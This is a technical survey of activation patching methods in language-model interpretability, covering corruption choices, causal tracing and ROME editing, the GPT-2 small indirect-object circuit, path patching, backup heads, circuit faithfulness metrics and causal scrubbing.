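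Replacing tokens can also give a sharper peak than adding noise. Zhang and Nanda tested both methods on arithmetic in GPT-J, using prompts with two solved examples followed by an unsolved one. They either added noise to the two numbers in the last problem or replaced them with random numbers, then patched one MLP at a time at the end of the prompt. For addition and subtraction, token replacement gave effects up to four times as concentrated as those from noise. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results. Researchers therefore can't correct for the choice of corruption by assuming that noise exaggerates every peak.

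The choice of corruption can also change which components appear important. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, adding noise and replacing the start year's last two digits with 01 identified largely different attention heads. Only the heads found by replacement fitted Hanna and colleagues' circuit well, and the noise results were scattered across the model.

Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever possible, and noise only when a prompt has no comparable replacement or the tokens cannot be aligned.

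### One layer or a window of layers

Meng and colleagues found that the effect of patching MLPs peaked at layer 17, but each patch covered ten layers. The patch centred on layer 17 covered layers 13 to 22, so the result shows the joint effect of all ten, not that layer 17 has a large effect by itself.

To test how much the window adds, Zhang and Nanda patched each MLP in GPT-2 XL separately and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. They compared the highest sum with the highest effect from patching the same number of layers together. When they used noise as the corruption and probability as the score, patching the layers together had a higher peak effect at every window size.

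| Layers in the window | Joint peak divided by the peak of summed single-layer effects |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Single-layer patching gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. With other combinations of corruption and score, the window's effect was also stronger, typically by at least 20%.

Zhang and Nanda offer two explanations. When a patch restores only one MLP, the MLPs around it still receive a mostly corrupted residual stream and add corrupted outputs. Patching a window of MLPs replaces those outputs too, which stops some of the corrupted information from reaching later layers. The layers may also work together on a computation that none of them can complete alone.

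Like Vig and colleagues' ratio of probabilities, the score can produce the same excess even if the layers do not influence each other. Suppose the model chooses between two answers, the corrupted logit difference is −4, and restoring each of three MLPs adds 1 to it. Restoring one raises the probability of the correct answer from 1.8% to 4.7%, so the three separate effects add up to about 9 percentage points. Restoring all three brings the logit difference to −1 and the probability to 26.9%, a gain of 25 points. The joint effect is nearly three times the sum, although the contributions to the logit difference are additive. But this cannot explain the whole gap in GPT-2 XL, because windows also gave higher peaks when Zhang and Nanda scored by logit difference.

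They advise researchers to patch single layers first and to use windows only if the individual effects are too small to detect. Researchers who use a window should report the result for its whole range of layers. This applies to Meng and colleagues' MLP results, but not to the 8.7-point effect of restoring a single residual stream state.

### Which token matters depends on the score

The original study also located recall at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda tested this by patching MLPs at every position, in windows of five layers. They summed the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

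| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token dominates under both noise and token replacement when effects are measured by probability. When they are measured by logit difference, it has only a small lead under token replacement, and the middle tokens have a larger total effect under noise. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency with other window sizes and in GPT-J.

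Probability exaggerates the contrast because it changes little near 0. Suppose the corrupted logit difference is again −4, and that restoring a middle token adds 2 while restoring the last token adds 4. The last token then has twice the effect on the logit difference. In a choice between two answers, the first patch raises the probability of the correct answer by 10 points and the second raises it by 48, so the last token has almost five times the effect when measured by probability.

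The choice of score matters more under token replacement, possibly because a replaced subject usually makes a different answer likely, so the probability of the original answer starts close to zero. Zhang and Nanda observed such low starting probabilities in their arithmetic experiments and found them less common under noise.

The logit difference also has a weakness with noisy prompts, because adding noise doesn't determine which wrong answer to compare with the correct one. Zhang and Nanda used the answer to the paired prompt, whether they added noise or replaced the subject. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses a false answer supplied by the dataset, such as "Milan" for a road in Virginia. In both designs, part of a patch's effect may come from lowering the logit of an answer that the noisy prompt had not made more likely.

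### Does the traced layer predict where to edit?

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by editing the model's weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP as a memory that maps a vector *k* for the subject to a vector *v* for what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds a vector *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix *W* so that the subject's vector *k*\* produces *v*\*:

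$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda \propto v_* - Wk_*$$

Here *C* describes how such subject vectors vary in ordinary text and keeps the edit from disturbing other facts more than necessary. In GPT-2 XL, edits at the last subject token carried over best to reworded prompts, with a peak at layer 18. That layer is close to the traced peak, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

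Hase and colleagues tested the connection for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, all of which the model completed correctly, and edited each one separately at nine of its 28 layers. They used tracing windows of five MLP layers and took the strongest effect over all tokens as a layer's tracing effect. Their measure of editing success was how far the edit raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible increase:

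$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Tracing effects were a poor guide to where a fact could be edited. At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, so facts with stronger effects were slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

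These scores left little variation for tracing to explain. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28, so most of the variation probably came from failures there. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and other methods, including fine-tuning at one layer or five. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

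Fine-tuning the model to give the correct answer to a prompt with a noisy subject showed the clearest connection. This task is nearly the same as causal tracing and has little practical use. Even there, tracing explained only an additional 3% of the variation.

The two studies are fairly easy to reconcile. Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. The average trace and the average editing score can both peak in the middle layers even if an individual fact's trace doesn't predict where to edit it. They had also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, edits should succeed over a wide range of layers regardless of the trace. Hase and colleagues found roughly this, although the range in GPT-J extended well beyond the middle.

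Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. They still regard causal tracing as a reasonable way to find which states carry a fact. The weight change that works best can be in a different place from the states that carry the fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the model had stored the fact at the edited location.

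Later work has not settled on one practice. *Moir* (2026) traces six model configurations and edits the block of neighbouring layers with the largest summed effect. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers of Gemma 3. Choosing layers by tracing raised one of two generalisation scores from 70.90 to 75.01 but lowered one of the scores for leaving other knowledge intact from 19.83 to 17.43. The remaining scores changed by less than half a point. Choosing layers separately for each input raised the same generalisation score to 76.25. The last layers are a weak baseline, since the final layer was the only layer where ROME did poorly in GPT-J.

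### Retests in newer models

Recent studies have mostly confirmed the broad pattern. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models, some of which generate text by filling in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. All four had an early site at the last subject token, where MLPs had most of the effect, and a late site at the answer position, where attention did. Qwen and Dream, a diffusion model that started from Qwen's weights, also showed a smaller attention effect in the early layers. This study again patched MLPs and attention in windows because single layers had little effect. Disabling the MLPs directly pointed to the same early-to-middle layers.

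*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masks tokens instead of adding noise, a natural corruption for diffusion models because they process masked tokens throughout training. In LLaDA-8B, restoring the MLP outputs at the subject in layers 0 to 8 gave an effect of 0.917, close to the 0.967 from restoring them in all layers. Restoring layers 18 to 25 gave only 0.207. MLPs at the subject are therefore important even without Gaussian noise, although in this model the effective layers start at layer 0.

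Other studies vary which words they corrupt. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines questions with several correct answers, which the model lists in sequence. When the researchers added noise to the subject, early MLPs had their main effect at the subject token. When they added noise to the answers already given, the early MLP effect moved to those answers. *PRISM Edit* (2026) adapts the method to facts that change over time by corrupting the subject and the date separately. The traced location thus depends on which information the corruption removes, as it does with pairs of ordinary prompts.

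The exact layer varies more than the general region. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the tracing experiments in Gemma-2-2B and chose to edit layers 3 to 10, where the results of freezing the MLPs differed most from those of freezing attention. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the layers with the strongest effects depend on the form in which a prompt presents a rule, such as a formula or a description, so it edits separate groups of layers for different forms.

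Rewording the prompt can move the peak even when the fact stays the same. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring where models store facts, traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle, rewording moved the peak from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, but shifts of four layers or more are a problem for editing methods that change a single layer.

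## Indirect objects: which names to change

A factual prompt usually has one subject to replace, but when a prompt mentions several names, the researcher must decide which to change. The best-known example is indirect object identification. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A model can get this right by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other.

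Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out which attention heads GPT-2 small uses for this task. They generated prompts from 15 templates, using single-token names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The correct name's average probability was 49%.

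Researchers still use this task and model as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy for GPT-2 small, 79.7%. The gap may come from the scoring. If the model ranks "the" first, "Mary" second and "John" third, its answer is correct when the scoring compares only the two names, but wrong when "Mary" has to be the top prediction.

### The circuit

Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes:

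| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce a similar signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last word, pick up this signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
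| Name movers | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names like the name movers, but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly contribute little until the name movers are missing |

The usual notation for a head gives its layer and its number, both counted from zero. The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and the negative name movers are 10.7 and 11.10.

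To check that name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues simulated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers scored 98% on the same test with the sign of their output reversed. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce the penalty for wrong predictions during training.

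The circuit leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP other than the first did little harm, but removing all the MLPs after the first made the model unable to do the task.

### Path patching

Ordinary patching cannot show whether a head writes the answer itself or influences a later head that does. S-inhibition heads and name movers can both have large effects on the output, although only the name movers write "Mary" into it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate direct effects from indirect ones. It measures the effect of one head, the sender, on one later component, the receiver, excluding any effect that passes through other heads.

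As the corrupted input, they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the office, Carol gave a book to". Researchers call these ABC prompts. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the ABC prompt, and save the output of every head.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender set to its ABC value and all other heads frozen at their clean values. The MLPs recompute as usual. Save the value that the receiver would take in this run.
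3. Run the clean prompt once more, overwriting only the receiver with the saved value. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

This kind of path patching is noising along selected connections. The receiver is the final residual stream when measuring a head's direct effect on the output.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Patching the three name movers' direct paths to the output lowered the logit difference a lot, and patching those of the two negative name movers raised it. They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries. A query is a vector that is compared with a key at each position to determine where a head attends. They found the four S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching the paths from all four heads to the name movers' queries made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to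 "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads depend mainly on what they copy from the second "John". Tracing that information back led to duplicate token heads and induction heads, and tracing the keys of the induction heads led to the previous token heads. Heimersheim and Nanda mention that path patching can also show whether a head affects the output directly. Suppose patching head A changes the output, and a later head B receives A's signal. A may act only through B, or it may act directly while B boosts or cancels its signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, but path patching finds a direct connection from A to the output only in the second.

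### What each name change traces

The prompt mentions a name in three places, so there are many ways to corrupt it. These are the main ones, several of them from a list by Heimersheim and Nanda:

| Change | Names in order | Correct answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | John, Mary, John | Mary | |
| Swap the repeated name | John, Mary, Mary | John | Which name repeats, and the position of its first mention |
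| Exchange the names throughout | Mary, John, Mary | John | Which name repeats, but not the position |
| Reorder the first two | Mary, John, John | Mary | The position, but not which name repeats |
| Use new names in the same pattern | Alice, Bob, Alice | Bob | The names, but not the pattern |
| Replace the first two | Alice, Bob, John | None | The possible answers, and whether any name repeats |
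| Replace all three (ABC) | Alice, Bob, Carol | None | All the names, and whether any name repeats |

"Mary, John, Mary" changes both the positions and the roles of the names, since Mary now gives the book and John receives it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe it as changing only the positions. The correct answer is the second name in both prompts, so comparing them can trace the answer's identity but not its position, as Heimersheim and Nanda also conclude.

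A pair of prompts that differ in the order of the first two names needs a score other than the normalised effect. "Mary" is correct for both prompts, so their logit differences are nearly the same and its denominator would be close to zero. The pair is still useful because the model may reach the same answer from different internal signals. Mixing the two runs can then produce a wrong answer that neither prompt produces alone.

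Wang and colleagues used this to find out what the S-inhibition heads tell the name movers. The heads could be signalling "avoid John", "avoid the first name", or both. They copied the outputs of all four heads from prompts in which one signal was inverted or random, and measured the logit difference on the clean prompt:

| Signal for which name to avoid | Position signal unchanged | Position signal inverted |
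|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting only the position signal was enough to make the model prefer "John" on average. Inverting only the name signal halved the logit difference but left the answer correct. The six results nearly follow a sum of two separate effects:

$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{position}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{name}}$$

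Here each *S* is 1 when its signal is unchanged and −1 when it is inverted, and the name signal is 0 when the name is random. The average error is about 7% of the unpatched logit difference. Both signals affect the logit difference, but the position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal.

The position seems to be relative. Copying the outputs from prompts with a longer opening, but the same distance between the two mentions of the repeated name, left the logit difference at 3.57. The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching those heads from prompts with altered positions caused at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads from the same prompts. With prompts that had a different repeated name in the same place, the figure was less than 8%. The name signal must therefore reach the S-inhibition heads mostly by another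 route.

If the model depends on detecting repetition, it should do worse when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues tested prompts with an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the sentence about John's gift. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of them, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

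### Which heads each change finds

Zhang and Nanda tested how much it matters which names are corrupted when patching one head at a time without restricting the paths. They used denoising on 500 prompts and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. In one set of experiments, they corrupted only the second "John", by swapping it for "Mary" or adding noise to its embedding. In another, they kept the second "John" and corrupted the first two names, by substituting random names or adding noise.

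| Names corrupted | Corruption | Score | Name movers found (of 3) | Negative name movers found (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name | Replacement | Logit difference | 1 | 2 |
| Repeated name | Replacement | Probability | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated name | Noise | Logit difference | 1 | 2 |
| Repeated name | Noise | Probability | 0 | 2 |
| First two names | Replacement | Logit difference | 3 | 2 |
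| First two names | Replacement | Probability | 1 | 0 |
| First two names | Noise | Logit difference | 3 | 2 |
| First two names | Noise | Probability | 3 | 0 |

When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the repeated name, they found at most one name mover, head 9.9. Corrupting the first two names revealed all three name movers, except when they combined replacement with probability as the metric. The only other parts of the circuit it revealed were the negative name movers. It missed all the S-inhibition heads, three of which had stood out when the repeated name was swapped.

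Tracing a restored head's effect through the corrupted prompt explains this. When the prompt reads "John, Mary, Mary", restoring an S-inhibition head can direct the name movers back to the earlier "Mary", which they then copy. When it reads "Alice, Bob, John", the same restored signal directs them to "Bob". Restoring the S-inhibition head cannot recover "Mary" because the prompt no longer contains that name. Only restoring a head whose output already contains "Mary" can recover it, so this corruption singles out the name movers.

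The name movers missed in the first set of experiments were still working. The threshold rises with the spread of effects across all heads, so a few strong S-inhibition heads make a moderately strong name mover harder to detect. Each name mover also works against the other two, which still copy "John" in the corrupted run.

Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend corrupting different tokens in turn. They think finding the complete circuit also required path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

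### What noise does to the name movers

Zhang and Nanda used the same task to look for signs that noise puts the model off-distribution. On clean prompts, the name movers gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. Swapping the repeated name made them attend mainly to "John" instead, as they should. Adding noise to the repeated name made them split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

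The split alone is weak evidence that noise has damaged the name movers. Noising the embedding removes the information about which name repeats, and without it a working head might attend to both names. An ordinary prompt with three different names, such as "John, Mary, Alice", could produce the same split. Comparing the noisy prompts with that one would show how much of the change comes from the missing information.

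In a second, more informative test, Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads, which largely control where the name movers attend. After name replacement, this brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04, slightly more than full recovery, and nearly restored the clean attention pattern. After noise, the logit difference reached only 0.49 and the attention pattern did not recover. They suspect that noise also corrupts other information the name movers receive, and that restoring the S-inhibition heads cannot correct it.

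Noise also changed the apparent role of head 0.10, one of the duplicate token heads. This head normally attends from the second "John" to the first and helps with the task. Under noise, its attention to the first "John" mostly disappeared, and it appeared to hurt performance when performance was measured by probability. It is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy embedding directly. Zhang and Nanda call all this evidence tentative, but the change in head 0.10 and the failed restoration are together a better reason to prefer real names than the split attention is.

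### Heads that lower the correct answer

Scoring by probability can also hide heads that work against the correct answer. In the swapped prompt "John, Mary, Mary", the model gives "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03. A patch cannot lower this below zero, so the worst possible effect is −0.03:

$$P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}} \ge 0 - 0.03 = -0.03$$

The average effect over all heads was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015. To be two standard deviations below the mean, a head needed an effect of −0.027, almost the lowest possible value. Negative name mover 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so it went undetected.

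Suppose one patch raises the logit difference by 2 and another lowers it by 2. In a choice between two names, the first patch raises a probability of 0.03 to about 0.19, and the second lowers it to about 0.004. The gain in probability is about six times the loss, although the logit difference changes by the same amount in both cases.

Noise on the repeated name left "Mary" with a probability of 0.13, high enough for harmful heads to lower it noticeably, and both negative name movers stood out. With ABC prompts, the probability was only 0.0005, and Zhang and Nanda found neither head by probability. They report that they still found both by logit difference, although they write in their appendix that the plots for ABC prompts show no negative heads. That remark presumably refers to the plot for probability.

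### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages over ABC prompts. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching on the altered model and found other heads that now contributed directly to the answer. They chose eight of them as backup name movers, using a threshold of 2% that they describe as arbitrary.

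Only four of these eight heads behave much like name movers in the intact model. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both. One favours the first "John", and another attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit for that name. With the name movers removed, the negative name movers opposed the correct answer less, and 10.7 even began to support it. The overall drop was therefore small partly because some heads took over and partly because others opposed the answer less.

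Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout causes this compensation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which could teach the model not to rely on any single part. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout. Removing one attention layer during factual recall caused another to make up for part of the loss. The paper also found late MLPs that normally lower the score of the most likely token, somewhat as the negative name movers do. So dropout is not necessary for compensation, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

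Compensation also occurs on ordinary text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested individual heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens, replacing each head's output with its value on other text. For each head, the study used the 2% of tokens on which that head had the largest direct effect. The model compensated for many heads in later layers, but usually only partly. This happened even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention heads or MLPs after them. Backup heads cannot explain those cases, so the final rescaling step is a likely cause.

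### How the prompts affect noising and denoising

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared noising and denoising on this task. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two was 0.919 with swapped names and 0.509 with ABC prompts. In GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15 with ABC prompts. The cause is harder to identify in GPT-2 medium. Wang and colleagues studied that model only briefly and found that some of the heads that directly affect its output do not attend to either name.

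In GPT-2 small, the interaction effect explains which heads change rank. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 pairs of clean and ABC prompts. These are some of their results, in units of logit difference, with ranks out of 144:

| Head | Class | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) |
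| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 (3) | 0.378 (10) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 (143) | −0.828 (143) |

Denoising ranks the name movers in the top three. Noising ranks head 9.9 twelfth and makes 9.6 look like one of the most harmful heads in the model. The interaction for 9.9 is −2.281, almost as large in magnitude as its denoising effect, so a noising study would miss most of what this head can contribute.

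The later heads probably account for much of this. In the clean prompt, the negative name movers can attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, and Wang and colleagues found that they do so less when the name movers are removed. Noising 9.9 therefore removes an output that raises the "Mary" logit, but it also weakens the heads' effect in lowering it. An ABC prompt has no "Mary" to attend to, so when denoising inserts the output of 9.9, the negative heads are less able to counteract it. This would also explain why the interaction is much smaller, at −0.443, for 10.0, which is in the same layer as 10.7 and so cannot affect it.

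Path patching also uses noising, but it avoids the problem by freezing the other heads while measuring a head's direct effect on the output. It showed that head 9.6 directly supports the correct answer, whereas ordinary noising gives the head a negative score. The negative score is also correct, because removing 9.6 and letting the rest of the model respond raises the average logit difference.

Denoising with ABC prompts has the opposite weakness. It ranks only one of the nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads in the top 26, while noising ranks all nine there. Restoring one of these heads in an ABC prompt can signal that the first name repeats and so direct attention to the second name. But the second name is "Bob", so copying it does not help the model answer "Mary". Corrupting the same head in the clean prompt weakens a signal the model uses. Noising is therefore better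 for finding how the model detects repetition, and denoising is better for finding which heads can supply the answer.

The results also depend on exactly which names are swapped. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised with swapped names, the four induction heads no longer appeared in their results. Zhang and Nanda, who swapped only the repeated name, did find induction head 5.5, although they used denoising. These heads mainly signal where the repeated name first appeared, which changes when only the repeated name is swapped but not when the two names are exchanged throughout the prompt. The two results are therefore consistent if Vaidyanathan and colleagues exchanged the names throughout.

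These are averages over many prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the average. A thousand pairs of sentences are enough to estimate the averages well, but the heads could easily rank in a different order on a single pair.

A negative interaction also does not show that a head takes over when the name movers are removed. The four backup heads that resemble name movers all have negative interactions, but when Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's noising effect with and without the three name movers, the effect barely changed for three of the four. The effect of another backup head, 10.2, grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed, although its interaction was only −0.07. Head 11.2 went from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. A head can therefore contribute less in the clean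 run without being a substitute for the name movers, and finding the substitutes requires removing all the name movers together.

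## Testing a finished circuit: what replaces the rest of the network

Patching heads one at a time gives a researcher a list of heads that seem to matter. To test the list as a whole, the researcher keeps those heads, ablates everything else and measures the circuit's faithfulness. For the indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues computed this as the share of the logit difference that remained:

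$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{circuit}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{full model}}} \times 100\%$$

"Interpretability in the Wild" reports a score of 87%, meaning that the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's average logit difference of 3.56, or about 3.1. A score of 0% means that the circuit has no preference between the two names, and a negative score means that it prefers the wrong one. The score can exceed 100% if some of the replaced parts had been lowering the logit difference.

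### Six choices

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into such a test:

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or sparse-autoencoder features | Heads |
| Type of component | Nodes, connections, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
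| Replacement value | Zero, an average, noise, or the value on another input | Average over ABC prompts |
| Token positions | All positions, or only specified ones | Specified for each head |
| Direction | Corrupted values into a clean run, or clean values into a corrupted run | Corrupted into clean |
| Set to patch | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Here a node is a component's whole output, and ABC prompts contain three different names. Wang and colleagues did not replace the MLPs, which they treated as part of the routes between heads. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

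What counts as a good result depends on the direction of the intervention and the set of components it changes. In a clean run, corrupting the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and corrupting everything else should leave it intact. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit should bring the behaviour back, and restoring everything else should not.

A researcher can test whether a circuit is enough either by restoring its heads in a corrupted run or by corrupting every connection outside it in a clean run, but the two tests are not equivalent. In the first, heads outside the circuit also receive the restored heads' clean outputs and can pass them on. In the second, clean information can travel only along the circuit's own connections.

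### What moves the 87%

Miller and colleagues retested the indirect-object circuit and varied the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace connections instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use values from individual ABC prompts instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
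| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Use prompts that mention the repeated name first, not second | Higher |
| Divide for each prompt and then average | Substantially higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so replacing all other connections is the closest test of their hypothesis. The median score on that test was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does. This suggests that the circuit leaves out connections that normally weaken this preference.

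The two results about ABC prompts probably have the same cause. Taking values from a single ABC prompt is the same as averaging over a dataset of one. An average over a few prompts still contains information about their particular names, and adding more prompts reduces each name's influence. Wang and colleagues used about seven prompts per template.

The order of averaging and dividing matters because the full model's logit difference is small on some prompts. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues' method averages first, which gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%.

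Small denominators also help explain why some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. But small denominators don't explain why scores vary so much across ordinary prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model much better on average than on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

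A change in the test can also affect two circuits differently. Miller and colleagues tested a small attention-only model's circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions. Keeping only the specified token positions raised the score of the indirect-object circuit, but the documentation circuit scored poorly under the same restriction. They infer that its heads also matter at positions its description omits. Researchers therefore can't correct an old score with a fixed adjustment for each choice.

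### Counting x's

Some choices follow from the hypothesis. Miller and colleagues say that researchers should test a set of connections by replacing connections, and should respect token positions if the circuit specifies them. The replacement value is harder to choose because it partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a small compiled Tracr program.

At each position, the program outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are x's. For the input "y, x, z, x, w", it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The compiled model has two layers but uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's single attention head. The natural way to do the task with these parts is for the MLP to mark each x and the head to average the marks up to the current position. The head also has a direct connection from the input, but it uses that connection only for the position of each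 token.

Suppose a researcher replaces the values on this connection with those from "z, w, w, y, x". The third token changes from "z" to "w", but the head still receives the same positions, so the output stays the same. By this test, the connection is not part of the circuit. Zero ablation also removes the positions, which makes the model fail, so under zero ablation the connection has to be part of the circuit.

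This difference had distorted an earlier comparison of circuit-finding algorithms. Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested three, including ACDC, which works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose ablation barely changes the result. They scored the algorithms against the list of connections required under zero ablation, but the algorithms used resample ablation or approximated it, and none recovered the full list. Miller and colleagues tested versions of the algorithms that rank connections, and scored them against the list required under resample ablation. All three recovered that list perfectly, both for this program and for one that reverses a sequence.

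The indirect-object task has the same ambiguity. An ABC prompt still ends in words such as "gave a book to", so values taken from it preserve the information the model uses to predict that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include that mechanism, and mean ablation for those who want to assume it. But with zero ablation, the circuit may also have to include parts whose only role is to keep later states within their usual range.

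### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling, which replaces a component's output with its output on a randomly chosen input. The paper starts from the idea that when researchers say a component doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that its output carries no relevant information about the particular input, even if the model still needs that output to have its usual size and spread. Resampling tests this claim directly, whereas zero and mean ablation test whether the model would do equally well without the component.

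Causal scrubbing also replaces values inside the circuit. The researcher first states what each important component computes. The algorithm can then replace a component's value with the value it takes on any other input where that computation gives the same result.

Redwood Research gives an example with three numbers as input. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B does the same for the second number, and D combines the two checks. The hypothesis also treats the third number and component C as irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the algorithm can take A's value from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3, and it can take C's value from any input. It works backwards from the output and makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis is correct, the model's average loss, a measure of its prediction error, should stay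 the same.

Redwood Research tested this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They hypothesized that two heads check whether the string starts with an open parenthesis and contains equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. On their scale, 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled.

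| Hypothesis | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Roles of the three heads, plus the source of the first two heads' information | 88% |
| Roles of the three heads, plus the source of the third head's information | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more detailed because each added claim allows more swaps. Testing the full hypothesis combines values from up to 51 inputs in a single run. A vague hypothesis gets an easier test, so the scores don't rank these hypotheses by how well they explain the model.

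The method also helped improve a hypothesis. Redwood Research studied induction in a two-layer model, which means predicting that a repeated token will be followed by whatever followed it the first time. The simplest hypothesis about the induction heads recovered only 35% of performance on web text. This rose to 86% after the researchers revised the hypothesis to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and to include more routes for information from the first layer.

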